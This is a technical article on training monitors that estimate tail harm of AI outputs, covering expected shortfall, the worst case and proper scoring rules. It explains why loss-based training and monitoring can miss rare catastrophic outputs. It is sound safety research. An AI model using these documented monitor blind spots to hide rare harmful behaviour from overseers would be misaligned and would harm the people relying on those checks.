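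$$\frac{0.125\times 2+0.375\times 1}{0.5}=1.25.$$

Two distributions can each have expected shortfall 1 while their mixture has expected shortfall 1.25, so no loss elicits expected shortfall alone. For the worst 1%, the mixture's expected shortfall is again 1.25 if the second model scores 2 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise.

The value rises because the two models have different quantiles. The worst half of the outputs from the model with the 2s also includes harmless 0s. In the mixture's worst half, 1s from the other model replace those 0s. If two distributions share a quantile, no such replacement occurs, and their mixture's expected shortfall is the weighted average of theirs. A monitor for the expected shortfall therefore also needs the quantile, just as a monitor for the variance also needs the mean.

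### Expected shortfall as the minimum of an average

The remedy starts from a formula in Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. For a trial threshold $v$, define

$$\ell(v,y)=v+\frac{\max(y-v,0)}{1-\alpha}.$$

Expected shortfall is the lowest mean that $\ell$ can have, and the mean is lowest when $v$ is the quantile:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha=\min_v E[\ell(v,Y)].$$

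The slope of the mean loss in $v$ is $1-P(Y>v)/(1-\alpha)$. It is negative while more than a share $1-\alpha$ of outputs lies above $v$ and positive once less than that share does, so the mean loss is lowest at the $\alpha$-quantile. The loss $\ell$ is a version of the pinball loss, since $(1-\alpha)\,\ell(v,y)=L_\alpha(v,y)+(1-\alpha)\,y$ and the last term doesn't depend on the report $v$. At the quantile, the mean loss is $v$ plus the worst outputs' average excess over $v$, which equals their average score.

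For Model A at the 99% level, the correct threshold, $v=1$, gives $1+(0.001\times 999)/0.01=100.9$. A wrong threshold can only make the result too high. For example, $v=0$ gives 101.9, $v=2$ gives 101.8 and $v=500$ gives 550.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a continuous distribution to keep the argument simple. A follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete ones like Model A. Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted to choose investment portfolios with low expected shortfall, which means changing the distribution as well as measuring it.

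### A loss for the quantile and the shortfall together

The formula makes expected shortfall the minimum value of an expected loss, but elicitation requires it to be the minimizer, the report at which the minimum occurs. Training the monitor to report a second number $e$ with the squared loss $(e-\ell(v,y))^2$ does not solve this, because the monitor can lower that loss by reporting a $v$ that makes $\ell$ easy to predict. If it reports $v=e=1000$ for Model A, then $\ell$ equals 1000 for every output and the squared loss is always zero, although the true shortfall is 100.9.

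A loss that works, as long as the expected shortfall is positive, is

$$L(v,e,y)=\frac{\ell(v,y)}{e}+\ln e-1,$$

where $e$ is the reported shortfall and not Euler's number. Write $m(v)$ for the mean of $\ell(v,Y)$. The expected loss is then $m(v)/e+\ln e-1$. For any fixed $e$, it is lowest when $m(v)$ is lowest, which happens at the quantile. For any fixed $v$, the derivative in $e$ is $(e-m(v))/e^2$, so the best report is $e=m(v)$. Together these give $v=q_\alpha$ and $e=m(q_\alpha)=\mathrm{ES}_\alpha$.

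For Model A the minimum is at $v=1$ and $e=100.9$:

| Report for Model A at the 99% level | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| $v=1$, $e=100.9$ | 4.614 |
| $v=0$, $e=101.9$ | 4.624 |
| $v=1$, $e=200$ | 4.803 |
| $v=1$, $e=50$ | 4.930 |
| $v=1$, $e=1$ | 99.9 |

When $v$ is correct, the amount that an error in $e$ adds to the expected loss depends only on the ratio of the report to the truth. Reporting half the true shortfall adds 0.31, and reporting double adds 0.19. Reporting a tenth of it adds 6.70, and reporting ten times it adds 1.40. The loss therefore penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which is convenient for safety.

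The ratio property also means that the units don't matter. Multiplying every score and report by 1000 adds the same constant to every monitor's loss, so all comparisons between monitors stay the same. Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, prove that when the quantile and the shortfall are both positive, this is essentially the only joint loss with that property. (They write it for investment returns, where losses are negative, so the signs are reversed.)

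If a model's worst 1% of outputs are all harmless, the true shortfall is 0, and $\ln e$ falls without limit as the reported shortfall $e$ approaches 0. We can avoid this by adding 1 to every harm score. This also adds 1 to the quantile and the shortfall, so we subtract 1 from both afterwards.

### Fissler and Ziegel's theorem

The loss above belongs to a large family that Fissler and Ziegel found. In the notation for harm scores, its members have the form

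$$L(v,e,y)=(\mathbf 1\{y\le v\}-\alpha)\,(g(v)-g(y))+H(e)+H'(e)\,(\ell(v,y)-e),$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le v\}$ is 1 if $y\le v$ and 0 otherwise. The part with $g$ is a generalized pinball loss, and we may leave it out. Setting $g=0$ and $H(e)=\ln e$ gives the loss from the previous section.

The theorem states that such a loss elicits the quantile and the expected shortfall together under these conditions:

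- Every distribution in the class has a finite mean and a single $\alpha$ quantile.
- $g$ never decreases.
- $H$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so its slope is positive and keeps falling.

The averages in the loss must also be finite. Fissler and Ziegel also prove a converse, that every sufficiently smooth loss that elicits the pair has essentially this form if the class of distributions is rich enough.

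A short proof by Frongillo and Kash covers the case without $g$. For a fixed $v$, the expected loss is $H(e)+H'(e)(m(v)-e)$, which is the height at $m(v)$ of the line tangent to the curve $H$ at $e$. A strictly concave curve lies below its tangent lines, so the lowest height is $H(m(v))$, at $e=m(v)$. Since $H$ is increasing, the best $v$ is the one with the lowest $m(v)$. The same argument works for the minimum of any expected loss, not only for expected shortfall. For example, replacing $\ell(v,y)$ with $(v-y)^2$ gives a loss that elicits the mean and the variance together.

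Statisticians already knew that a monitor can learn the variance along with the mean, because the two carry the same information as the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$, which are both elicitable. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that a feature that isn't elicitable can be part of an elicitable list only through a conversion of this kind. The result disproved the conjecture, with expected shortfall as the counterexample. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely had proposed a joint loss in 2014, but it required a limit on the ratio of shortfall to quantile, and their proof only established a local minimum.

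Fissler and colleagues count every $\alpha$ quantile as correct, so they don't need the condition that there is only one. At the 99.9% level, any value from 1 to 1000 is a quantile for Model A, and $m(v)$ equals 1000 throughout that range. A monitor can report any of these quantiles, but it must still report a shortfall of 1000 to reach the minimum.

### How many numbers a feature needs

If a feature isn't elicitable, a monitor may still be able to compute it from several numbers that are elicitable together. Frongillo and Kash define a feature's elicitation complexity as the smallest $k$ for which some elicitable list of $k$ numbers determines the feature. Two numbers are enough for the variance, because the loss $(r_1-y)^2+(r_2-y^2)^2$ elicits the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$, and the variance is $r_2-r_1^2$. For Model A this is $1000.019-1.019^2$, or about 998.98.

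A feature can have complexity 1 without being elicitable. One example is the squared gap between a model's mean harm and a target of 1. The gap is 1 for a model that always scores 0 and for a model that always scores 2, but it is 0 for an even mixture of the two. The level sets therefore aren't convex, so the gap isn't elicitable. Its complexity is still 1 because a monitor can learn just the mean and compute the gap from it.

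Without a restriction, the definition would give every feature complexity 1, because a single real number has, in principle, enough digits to encode an entire distribution. Frongillo and Kash therefore count only lists that are "identifiable". For a single number $r$, this means that some function $V(r,y)$, like the one behind Steinwart and colleagues' theorem, has mean zero exactly when $r$ is correct. For the quantile of a continuous score, that function is $V=\mathbf 1\{y\le r\}-\alpha$. A list of $k$ numbers needs $k$ such mean-zero equations.

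With this restriction, the complexity of expected shortfall is exactly 2. To see why one number isn't enough, suppose a single elicitable and identifiable number $N$ determined the shortfall.

1. $N$ would also have to determine the quantile. Suppose two distributions had the same $N$ but different quantiles. They would have the same shortfall, and so would their mixture, because $N$ has convex level sets. But mixing distributions with different quantiles raises the shortfall above the average of the two, as in the example with 1.25.
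2. So all distributions with a given value of $N$ share a quantile. One linear equation defines the set of distributions with that value of $N$, and one linear equation defines the set with that quantile. Since the first set lies inside the second, the two must coincide.
3. Then every distribution with that quantile would have the same $N$, and so the same shortfall. This is false, because we can make the worst outputs worse without moving the quantile.

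The proof requires a rich enough class of distributions, such as one containing all mixtures of Pareto distributions (a standard heavy-tailed family). A similar argument gives 2 for the variance. The table lists some of Frongillo and Kash's other results under comparable conditions.

| Feature | Elicitation complexity |
|---|---|
| Harm rate at one threshold | 1 |
| Quantile at one level | 1 |
| Variance | 2 |
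| Expected shortfall at one level | 2 |
| Weighted average of expected shortfalls at $k$ levels | $k+1$ |
| Entropy of a distribution over $n$ outcomes | $n-1$ |

Complexity is the number of values a monitor outputs, not the number of parameters inside it. A network of any size can predict expected shortfall with two outputs. Predicting entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, takes as many outputs as predicting the whole distribution, an astronomically large number for a language model's possible answers.

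### Other summaries of the worst outputs

Expected shortfall is the mean of the worst outputs, but a developer may prefer another summary of them. Fissler and colleagues show when such a summary is elicitable together with the quantile. Suppose that a loss $S(x,y)$ elicits some feature of ordinary distributions, and that for every report $x$ it strictly increases with the score $y$. Then the loss

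$$S(x,\max(y,v))-\alpha\,S(x,v)$$

elicits the $\alpha$ quantile together with the same feature of the worst $1-\alpha$ of outputs. When $v$ is the quantile, the contributions of the outputs below it cancel on average, and what remains is the expected value of $S$ over the worst outputs. When $x$ is fixed, the formula is a generalized pinball loss for $v$, which is why $S$ must increase with $y$.

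Squared loss doesn't meet this condition, since it falls as $y$ increases toward the report and rises after that. We can often repair a loss by adding a function of $y$ alone, which doesn't change the best report. This works if the slope of $S$ in $y$ has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the report. The slope of squared loss, $2(y-x)$, has no such bound when reports can be arbitrarily large, but the slopes of other losses for the mean do.

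The theorem covers the tail expectile, an asymmetrically weighted mean of the worst outputs. In Model A, the worst 1% of outputs score 1 with probability 0.9 and 1000 with probability 0.1. Their expectile at $\tau=0.9$ is 500.5, about five times the expected shortfall. A developer who cares most about the very worst outputs could train a monitor on this feature, using the same number of outputs as for expected shortfall.

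A tail feature can be elicited together with the quantile only if the same feature of the whole distribution can be elicited alone, at least for scores with a lower limit. Variance cannot be elicited alone, so eliciting the variance of the worst outputs requires more than the quantile. A monitor could learn this variance by reporting the quantile, the tail mean and the tail mean of the squared score.

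Features that involve two systems can fail to be elicitable even when they have convex level sets. In finance, CoVaR is a quantile of one institution's losses when another institution is in distress. Fissler and colleagues cite a proof that CoVaR and the quantile of the other institution's losses are not jointly elicitable in general. An AI developer would face the same obstacle when estimating how harmful one agent's behavior gets while another agent's behavior is among its worst.

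### Training a monitor to predict tail severity

A developer can use a joint loss to train a monitor for tail severity in the same way as a monitor for the mean, except that the tail monitor produces two numbers for each prompt, $v$ and $e$. One scored output per prompt can again be enough if the monitor generalizes across similar prompts.

Patton and colleagues did this for stock markets. Their models predict each day's quantile and expected shortfall from past returns, with almost no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. On daily returns of four international stock indices from 1990 to 2016, they outperformed rolling windows and GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) trains neural networks for the task and limits the influence of extreme errors during training, which makes the estimates more stable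 but adds a bias. With harm scores, the extreme errors may be the catastrophes, so a developer would have to set that limit carefully.

The joint loss can be hard to minimize. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (Li, Zhang and He, 2026) notes that the minimization problem is neither smooth nor convex when a model predicts both numbers from other variables. A common two-step alternative fits the quantile with the pinball loss, then holds $v$ fixed and fits $e$ to $\ell(v,y)$ with squared loss. Squared loss is safe here because the monitor can no longer change $v$ to make $\ell$ easier to predict. For linear models whose noise has the same distribution everywhere, Li and colleagues find that the two-step method is at least as precise in large samples as the two joint methods they examined.

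Li and colleagues also give a convex loss that is minimized only by the correct coefficients for predicting expected shortfall, and it doesn't require a model of the quantile. Their loss contains the unknown expected shortfalls at other levels, which they must first estimate from the data, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

A lower joint loss shows that one monitor is better than another, but not that its reports are accurate. For Model A, reporting $v=1$ and $e=50$ gives a much lower expected loss than reporting $v=1$ and $e=20$ (4.93 against 7.04), but 50 is half the true shortfall. *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* (2026) draws the same distinction between comparative accuracy and calibration. To check calibration, a developer can compare the average of $\ell(v,y)$ on new outputs with the reported $e$, and check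 that about the right share of outputs exceeds $v$.

Joint elicitability doesn't supply more data about the tail. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, only 100 belong to the worst 1%. For a single distribution and $n$ samples, the results of Li and colleagues imply that the variance of the estimated shortfall is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{worst outputs})+\alpha\,(\mathrm{ES}_\alpha-q_\alpha)^2}{(1-\alpha)\,n}.$$

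For Model A with 10,000 outputs, this gives a standard error of about 32 on a true value of 100.9. Reducing the error to 10% of the true value would take about 98,000 outputs, of which about 98 would be catastrophes.

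## Worst-case behavior, and why matching the whole distribution does not fix it

Expected shortfall is an average, so a rare enough catastrophe hardly changes it. A developer who can't accept even one such output may prefer to control the worst case. No loss function elicits the worst case, and reporting other numbers alongside it doesn't help, although it did for expected shortfall. Training a model to imitate a whole distribution of safe behavior doesn't guarantee a safe worst case either, because the model can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still produce catastrophes that never appear in the data.

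### How a mixture changes the worst case

Suppose a service sends one query in a billion to a model whose outputs always have harm 1000, and every other query to Model B.

| Feature | Model B alone | With one part in a billion of harm 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.019 | 1.019001 |
| 99% quantile | 1.019 | 1.019 |
| Expected shortfall of the worst 1% | 1.019 | 1.0191 |
| Worst case | 1.019 | 1000 |

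The worst case $T$ of a mixture is the larger of the two parts' worst cases, however small one part is:

$$T(\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q)=\max(T(p),T(q))\quad\text{for }0<\lambda<1.$$

Brehmer and Strokorb call any feature with this property a max-functional. Their theorem on features that jump between two values rules out a loss for every max-functional that isn't constant. In 2015, Bellini and Bignozzi had already shown this for the worst case, but only for losses that meet extra regularity conditions.

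When a harm score has no upper limit, as with money lost, the worst case may be infinite for every model. Statisticians then compare tails by how slowly the probability of extreme scores falls. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a score $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-1/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the tail index. A small difference in the tail index can greatly change the extremes. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) compares two distributions with a median of 1 and tail indices of 1 and 1.1. The level that 1% of outcomes exceed is 99 for the first and 138 for the second. By the same formulas, the levels that one outcome in a million exceeds are about 1 million and 3.5 million.

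The tail index is also a max-functional, because a mixture's tail is as heavy as the heaviest tail among its components. Brehmer and Strokorb prove the same for every feature that ranks distributions only by how heavy their tails are.

### Why a longer list of numbers does not help

A monitor can learn expected shortfall by reporting the quantile too, but this approach fails for the worst case. Suppose Model A instead has harm 9991 with probability 0.0001, harm 1 with probability 0.0199 and harm 0 otherwise. The mean is still 1.019, the 99% quantile is still 1 and the expected shortfall of the worst 1% is still 100.9, but the worst case has risen from 1000 to 9991. No formula can therefore recover the worst case from those three numbers.

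Brehmer and Strokorb prove that adding more numbers doesn't solve the problem. They consider elicitable lists of $k$ numbers that meet three conditions:

- Each number in the list is also elicitable alone.
- Each number changes continuously as we change the proportions of a mixture.
- The lists that distributions in the class can produce fill some region of $k$-dimensional space, however small.

Suppose the class of distributions contains all mixtures of its members, and for every member there is another with a larger worst case. Then no finite list of this kind determines the worst case, so the worst case has infinite elicitation complexity, whereas expected shortfall has complexity 2. No loss elicits the worst case jointly with such a list, and no loss elicits it even among distributions for which the list's values are already known.

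The proof has three steps. Assume that some list does determine the worst case.

1. Take two distributions whose lists lie in the region and differ in only one number. As we mix them, that number moves continuously from one value to the other, and the rest stay fixed because each has convex level sets. The worst case is the same for all these mixtures, so it doesn't depend on that number.
2. Repeating this for every number in the list shows that all lists inside a small box go with the same worst case, $C$.
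3. Now mix a tiny amount of any other distribution into one whose list is inside the box. The list stays inside the box, so the worst case is still $C$. But the worst case of a mixture is at least as high as that of each part, so no distribution in the class has a worst case above $C$.

This contradicts the assumption that the worst cases have no largest value. If there is a largest value, a list can sometimes determine the worst case, but this is of little use. With a five-grade judge, for example, the four harm rates that determine the whole distribution also determine the worst case, which is the top grade unless the rate of top grades is exactly zero. A monitor would have to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in a billion, and under squared loss the penalty for confusing them is $10^{-18}$. Brehmer and Strokorb can remove this exception by requiring that the possible lists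 form an open set. This rules out lists whose numbers can reach the edge of their range, as a rate of exactly zero does.

The requirement that each number be elicitable alone excludes the pair of a quantile and expected shortfall, because expected shortfall isn't elicitable alone. Brehmer and Strokorb think that a more technical proof could relax the requirement, but they did not pursue one. The altered Model A suggests that they are right, because keeping a few averages fixed leaves room to add a more extreme score if we can adjust the probabilities of enough other scores to compensate.

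### Imitation with almost no loss and a far worse tail

Pretraining targets the entire distribution instead of one feature. As *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out, optimizing a strictly proper scoring rule drives the model's distribution to match the true one. An exact match would have the right worst case, but Brehmer and Strokorb show that a distribution can be close to the true one, as measured by the loss, and still have the wrong worst case.

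Write $L(q;p)$ for the expected loss of a model $q$ on data from $p$. Let $c$ be a distribution of catastrophic outputs, and let $m=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon c$ be a model that copies the data except in a share $\varepsilon$ of its outputs. Expected loss is linear in the data distribution, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m;p)=L(m;m)-\varepsilon\,L(m;c).$$

Under a proper scoring rule, no model has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. This means that $L(m;m)\le L(p;m)$ and $L(m;c)\ge L(c;c)$. Substituting both and expanding $L(p;m)$ gives

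$$L(m;p)-L(p;p)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\big[L(p;c)-L(c;c)\big].$$

The left side is the excess loss of the contaminated model on the real data. The bracket is the excess loss that a perfect copy of the data would have if every outcome were a catastrophe. If the bracket is finite, the excess loss goes to zero with $\varepsilon$, while the worst case of $m$ stays at least as bad as that of $c$. So for every proper scoring rule with finite expected losses, some models have a far worse tail than the data but an expected loss as close to the minimum as we like.

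For log loss, the bracket is infinite when the data give catastrophes zero probability, so we need a direct calculation. The contaminated model gives each output $y$ in the data probability $(1-\varepsilon)p(y)$, and its loss on that output is

$$-\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p(y)\big)=-\ln p(y)-\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

The excess is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, or about $\varepsilon$ nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the excess is about a millionth of a nat per output, and the model produces about 1000 catastrophes in a billion outputs. The excess doesn't depend on what the extra outputs are, so a model that instead puts a millionth of its probability on harmless typos absent from the data has the same log loss.

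Such a small excess is very hard to measure. If the log loss of individual outputs has a standard deviation of 1 nat, a developer would have to average the loss over a trillion outputs to bring the standard error down to a millionth of a nat. The developer also doesn't know the minimum loss to compare that average to.

A small share of catastrophes is also hard to train away. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls this share through $\varepsilon=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a standard way of turning a raw score into a probability. The slope of the excess loss in $\theta$ is exactly $\varepsilon$, so it shrinks as catastrophes become rarer. Under gradient descent, $\varepsilon$ falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, and each halving takes about as long as all the training before it. Real networks are less predictable because each parameter affects many outputs, so training on common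 outputs can also raise or lower the probability of rare ones.

Log loss limits the catastrophe rate. If the data contain no catastrophes and a model's expected log loss is within $\delta$ nats of the minimum, its catastrophe rate is at most $1-e^{-\delta}$. If the data do contain some, Pinsker's inequality implies that the model's catastrophe rate differs from the data's by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner use this inequality to analyze log loss in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*. These bounds are too weak for rare catastrophes. For example, a model within 0.01 nats of the minimum per response could give a catastrophic response about 1% of the time.

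Other scoring rules can be even less sensitive. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes training language models on two alternatives to log loss, the Brier and spherical scores. Under the Brier score, the excess loss from a share $\varepsilon$ of catastrophes is at most $2\varepsilon^2$, which is two trillionths when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million.

### The opposite error has no upper limit

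Log loss penalizes omissions much more heavily than additions. A model that gives zero probability to an output in the data has infinite expected loss, however rare that output is. N-gram models, an older type of language model, predict each word from the few before it by counting phrases in their training text. Unless adjusted, they give zero probability to any phrase they haven't counted. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains that designers "smooth" these models, giving unseen words some probability, to avoid infinite loss on new text.

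Haghtalab and colleagues found a milder version of the same pressure in a simple model of English spelling. They added 12% French and German words to the training data. The model trained on log loss fitted common English words worse than a model trained on a loss that penalized missing the foreign words less.

Even the infinite penalty may not appear in training. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a uniform distribution over $N$ possible outputs and a model that omits one of them. The expected log loss is infinite, but a sample much smaller than $N$ will probably not include the omitted output. With a million possible outputs and 100,000 samples, the chance that the sample leaves it out is about 90%. The flawed model then has a slightly lower loss on the sample than the true distribution, because it gives every other output slightly more probability.

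### Weighting the tail or combining several scores

Giving the tail more weight in the loss does not solve the problem. Weather forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies squared loss to the predicted rate of exceeding every threshold and adds up the results. If the data come from Model B and a model adds catastrophes of harm 1000 at a rate $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, its excess CRPS is about $999\,\varepsilon^2$, or one billionth. Multiplying the losses at high thresholds by a billion raises the excess to about 1. But if the catastrophes occur once in a billion outputs, the same weighting gives an excess of only about a millionth. Taillardat and colleagues prove that no weighting of the CRPS avoids the problem, and Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem extends this to every proper scoring rule with finite expected losses.

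Taillardat and colleagues also simulated a million forecasts of a quantity whose distribution has a light tail given current conditions. One forecaster ignored the conditions and always issued the same heavy-tailed distribution. Another used the conditions and had the right type of tail, but exaggerated the scale by 80%. The first forecaster's average CRPS was 14% above the ideal, and the second's was 23% above it. This ranking isn't unreasonable, since exaggerating the scale is an error, but it doesn't show which forecaster has the right type of tail.

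Something similar happens with trained networks. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) trained the same network 100 times to predict wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, varying only the randomness of training. All 100 networks had nearly the same average CRPS, and their predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies well overall. For strong winds, however, the networks ranged from fairly reliable to badly wrong.

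When Wessel and colleagues added a tail-weighted CRPS to these networks' loss, the average error in tail calibration fell by 49%, and overall calibration improved slightly. A direct penalty on tail miscalibration worked better for a simpler linear model, reducing its tail error by 65%, but its overall calibration error nearly tripled. These results are consistent with the theorem, because "strong" here meant roughly the top 2.5% of wind speeds, and weighting can improve predictions of events that appear regularly in the data. Wessel and colleagues had too little data to study higher thresholds.

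Using many scoring rules does not solve the problem either, even though a tail error with little effect on one rule may have a large effect on another. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using the inequality from the previous argument. Suppose a scoring rule gives an excess loss of at least 1 to a model with catastrophes at a rate of one in a million. By the inequality, the same rule must give a clean model an excess loss of about a million when the data are all catastrophes. To detect catastrophes at every rate, however low, the collection would need rules for which the clean model's excess loss grows without limit, and this is impossible for a finite collection of rules with finite expected losses.

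An infinite collection of scoring rules might expose a wrong tail, but judging a model by its largest excess under any of the rules would be "all or nothing", as Allen and colleagues put it. On data with a heavier tail than the model's, the largest excess would be infinite whether the model's tail was slightly or much too light. This measure would therefore be no use for ranking imperfect models, which is the main purpose of a scoring rule.

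### Checking the tail without an average score

Allen and colleagues propose comparing tails through ratios, and their definition of tail calibration has two requirements. First, the rate at which outcomes exceed a high threshold, divided by the average predicted rate, should approach 1 as the threshold rises. Second, the outcomes above the threshold should be distributed as the forecasts predict. Both are necessary because a forecast can have the right shape above the threshold and still be wrong about the rate by any factor.

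The ratio of observed to predicted frequency doesn't shrink as an event gets rarer. If a model predicts catastrophes once in a million outputs and the data have none, the ratio is 0 instead of 1. But rejecting a predicted rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million outcomes without a catastrophe. The check is also harder for language models than for weather forecasts, which are explicit distributions over numbers. A language model gives probabilities to texts, so a developer has to sample many texts and score them to estimate the harm rate those probabilities imply.

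Another approach is to apply a scoring rule only to the largest observations. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, take the $k$ largest scores in a sample and divide each by the next largest, $Y_{(k+1)}$. For heavy-tailed data, as the sample grows and $k$ becomes a smaller fraction of it, the distribution of these ratios approaches a Pareto distribution that depends only on the tail index. Two different tail indices lead to two different Pareto distributions, which a strictly proper scoring rule can distinguish. With log loss, the best-scoring tail index is the average logarithm of the ratios,

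$$\hat\gamma=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{Y_{(i)}}{Y_{(k+1)}},$$

which statisticians already knew as the Hill estimator.

This is consistent with Brehmer and Strokorb because the threshold rises with the sample size, whereas a weighted score with a fixed threshold always evaluates the same part of the distribution. In simulations with a true tail index of 1, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger used log loss to choose among candidate values of 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, the choice was not reliably correct. With 100,000, it was always correct for one family of distributions, but for another it was reliable only when $k$ was a small fraction of the sample.

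The method assumes that the tail follows a power law with no upper limit, so it doesn't suit a judge whose top grade is 1. It also extrapolates from the largest scores in the sample. If a model has a separate kind of failure that occurs once in a billion outputs, a sample of 100,000 will almost certainly contain no example of it.

### Less extreme targets

Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often don't need max-functionals for their own sake. In many applications, people use the tail index to extrapolate to a high quantile or an expected shortfall, and those features have suitable losses.

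AI developers who fear even one catastrophe can often replace the worst case in a similar way, using the chance of at least one catastrophe in $N$ outputs, because they are usually concerned with a finite number of outputs. If each output is independently catastrophic with probability $h$, that chance is $1-(1-h)^N$. For a billion outputs, it is 63% if $h$ is one in a billion and 0.1% if $h$ is one in a trillion. The worst case is the same at both rates, although the risk differs by a factor of more than 600. A harm rate is elicitable, so a monitor can in principle estimate $h$ and compute the chance from it, though estimating such a small rate requires an enormous number of outputs.

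### The worst case is the same for every language model

For language models, the literal worst case over outputs is an especially poor target. The worst case over prompts is a separate problem. A language model computes a score for each token, exponentiates it and divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores, so apart from rounding, no token has a probability of exactly zero. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string up to the length limit, including the worst one, has a positive probability.

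If two models have the same vocabulary and length limit, and the same judge scores them, they have the same worst case, which is the most harmful string that can be written with those tokens within that limit. Safety training can make that string extremely improbable, but it doesn't change the worst case.

The argument fails if the sampling software excludes some tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes truncation sampling, which sets the probability of some tokens to zero, often those below a threshold. Developers use it because sampling from the full distribution often produces unnatural text. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* uses experiments with smoothed n-gram models to show how this can happen. A single stray word can lead to nonsense because it puts the model in a context that never occurred in training, where its probabilities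 are poor.

With truncation, different models can have different worst cases, but the worst case is still a bad guide to risk. Suppose the software excludes tokens with probability below 0.001. A harmful string of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.001, is still possible, although the untruncated model would produce it with probability $10^{-600}$. But a harmful string whose first token has probability 0.0009 becomes impossible, even if the remaining tokens are nearly certain, so that the untruncated model would produce it about nine times in 10,000.

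## Average, typical and most likely outputs

The worst case depends only on which outputs are possible, however improbable. A developer could instead judge a model by its most probable output, by what it usually writes, or by an average over its outputs. When the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the most probable answer is also the usual one, but for long texts, the most probable output can be one the model almost never writes.

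### A biased coin tossed 100 times

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. Its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5\times10^{-23}$. If we repeated the 100 tosses a billion times a second, we would wait nearly half a million years, on average, to see it.

Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable than all heads. But there are about $1.4\times10^{28}$ such sequences, so together they come up 8% of the time. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads come up 97% of the time.

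The average differs from both the typical and the most likely sequence. If we write heads as 1 and tails as 0, the average over many sequences is 0.6 in every position, which isn't a possible sequence.

We can define "typical" precisely using entropy. The surprisal of a result with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, and the entropy $H$ is the average surprisal. For one toss,

$$H=-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673\text{ nats}.$$

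The surprisal of a whole sequence is the sum of the surprisals of its tosses. By the law of large numbers, a long random sequence almost certainly has a surprisal per toss close to $H$. The typical set contains the sequences $y$ of $n$ tosses for which

$$\left|-\tfrac1n\ln p(y)-H\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.041$, the typical sequences are exactly those with 50 to 70 heads. Each has a probability of roughly $e^{-nH}$, so it takes roughly $e^{nH}$ of them to make up most of the probability. The sequence of all heads is too probable to be typical. Its surprisal is 0.511 per toss, which is more than $\varepsilon$ below $H$ however many tosses we make.

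### Typical texts and degenerate modes

A language model's tokens are not independent, and its uncertainty changes from one token to the next. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses a version of the coin result that allows for this. As a sampled text gets longer, its surprisal per token almost certainly approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions along that text. An output is typical if these two values are close.

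Greedy decoding produces texts that are too probable to be typical. The surprisal of the most probable token is never above the entropy, and equals it only when all possible tokens are equally likely.

Greedy decoding doesn't always find the mode. Suppose a model starts its answer with "I" 60% of the time and with "No" 40% of the time. After "I" there are ten equally likely continuations, and after "No" there is only one. Greedy decoding starts with "I" and produces a text with probability 0.06, but the mode is the text that starts with "No", which has probability 0.4.

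Even a perfectly trained model can have a useless mode, as Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show with a simple calculation. Suppose a prompt has $N$ equally likely good answers, but a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 bad answers instead. Each good answer then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one has probability $\varepsilon/10$, so the bad answers are the most likely ones whenever

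$$\varepsilon>\frac{10}{N+10}.$$

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the threshold is one third. For a scientific abstract with $2^{100}$ possible wordings, it is $7.9\times10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a model that matches the data distribution exactly produces a bad abstract only once in a trillion samples, but its most likely abstract is bad.

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the exact modes of real models. LLaMA-7B's most likely response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one right answer. These models are old, but the calculation applies to a perfect model too, so better training alone would not remove the problem.

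The most likely output can also be better than nearly everything the model writes. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, a model writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability 1/10. The most likely story has no misspellings, but sampled stories have ten on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none.

### Why no loss elicits the mode of a continuous score

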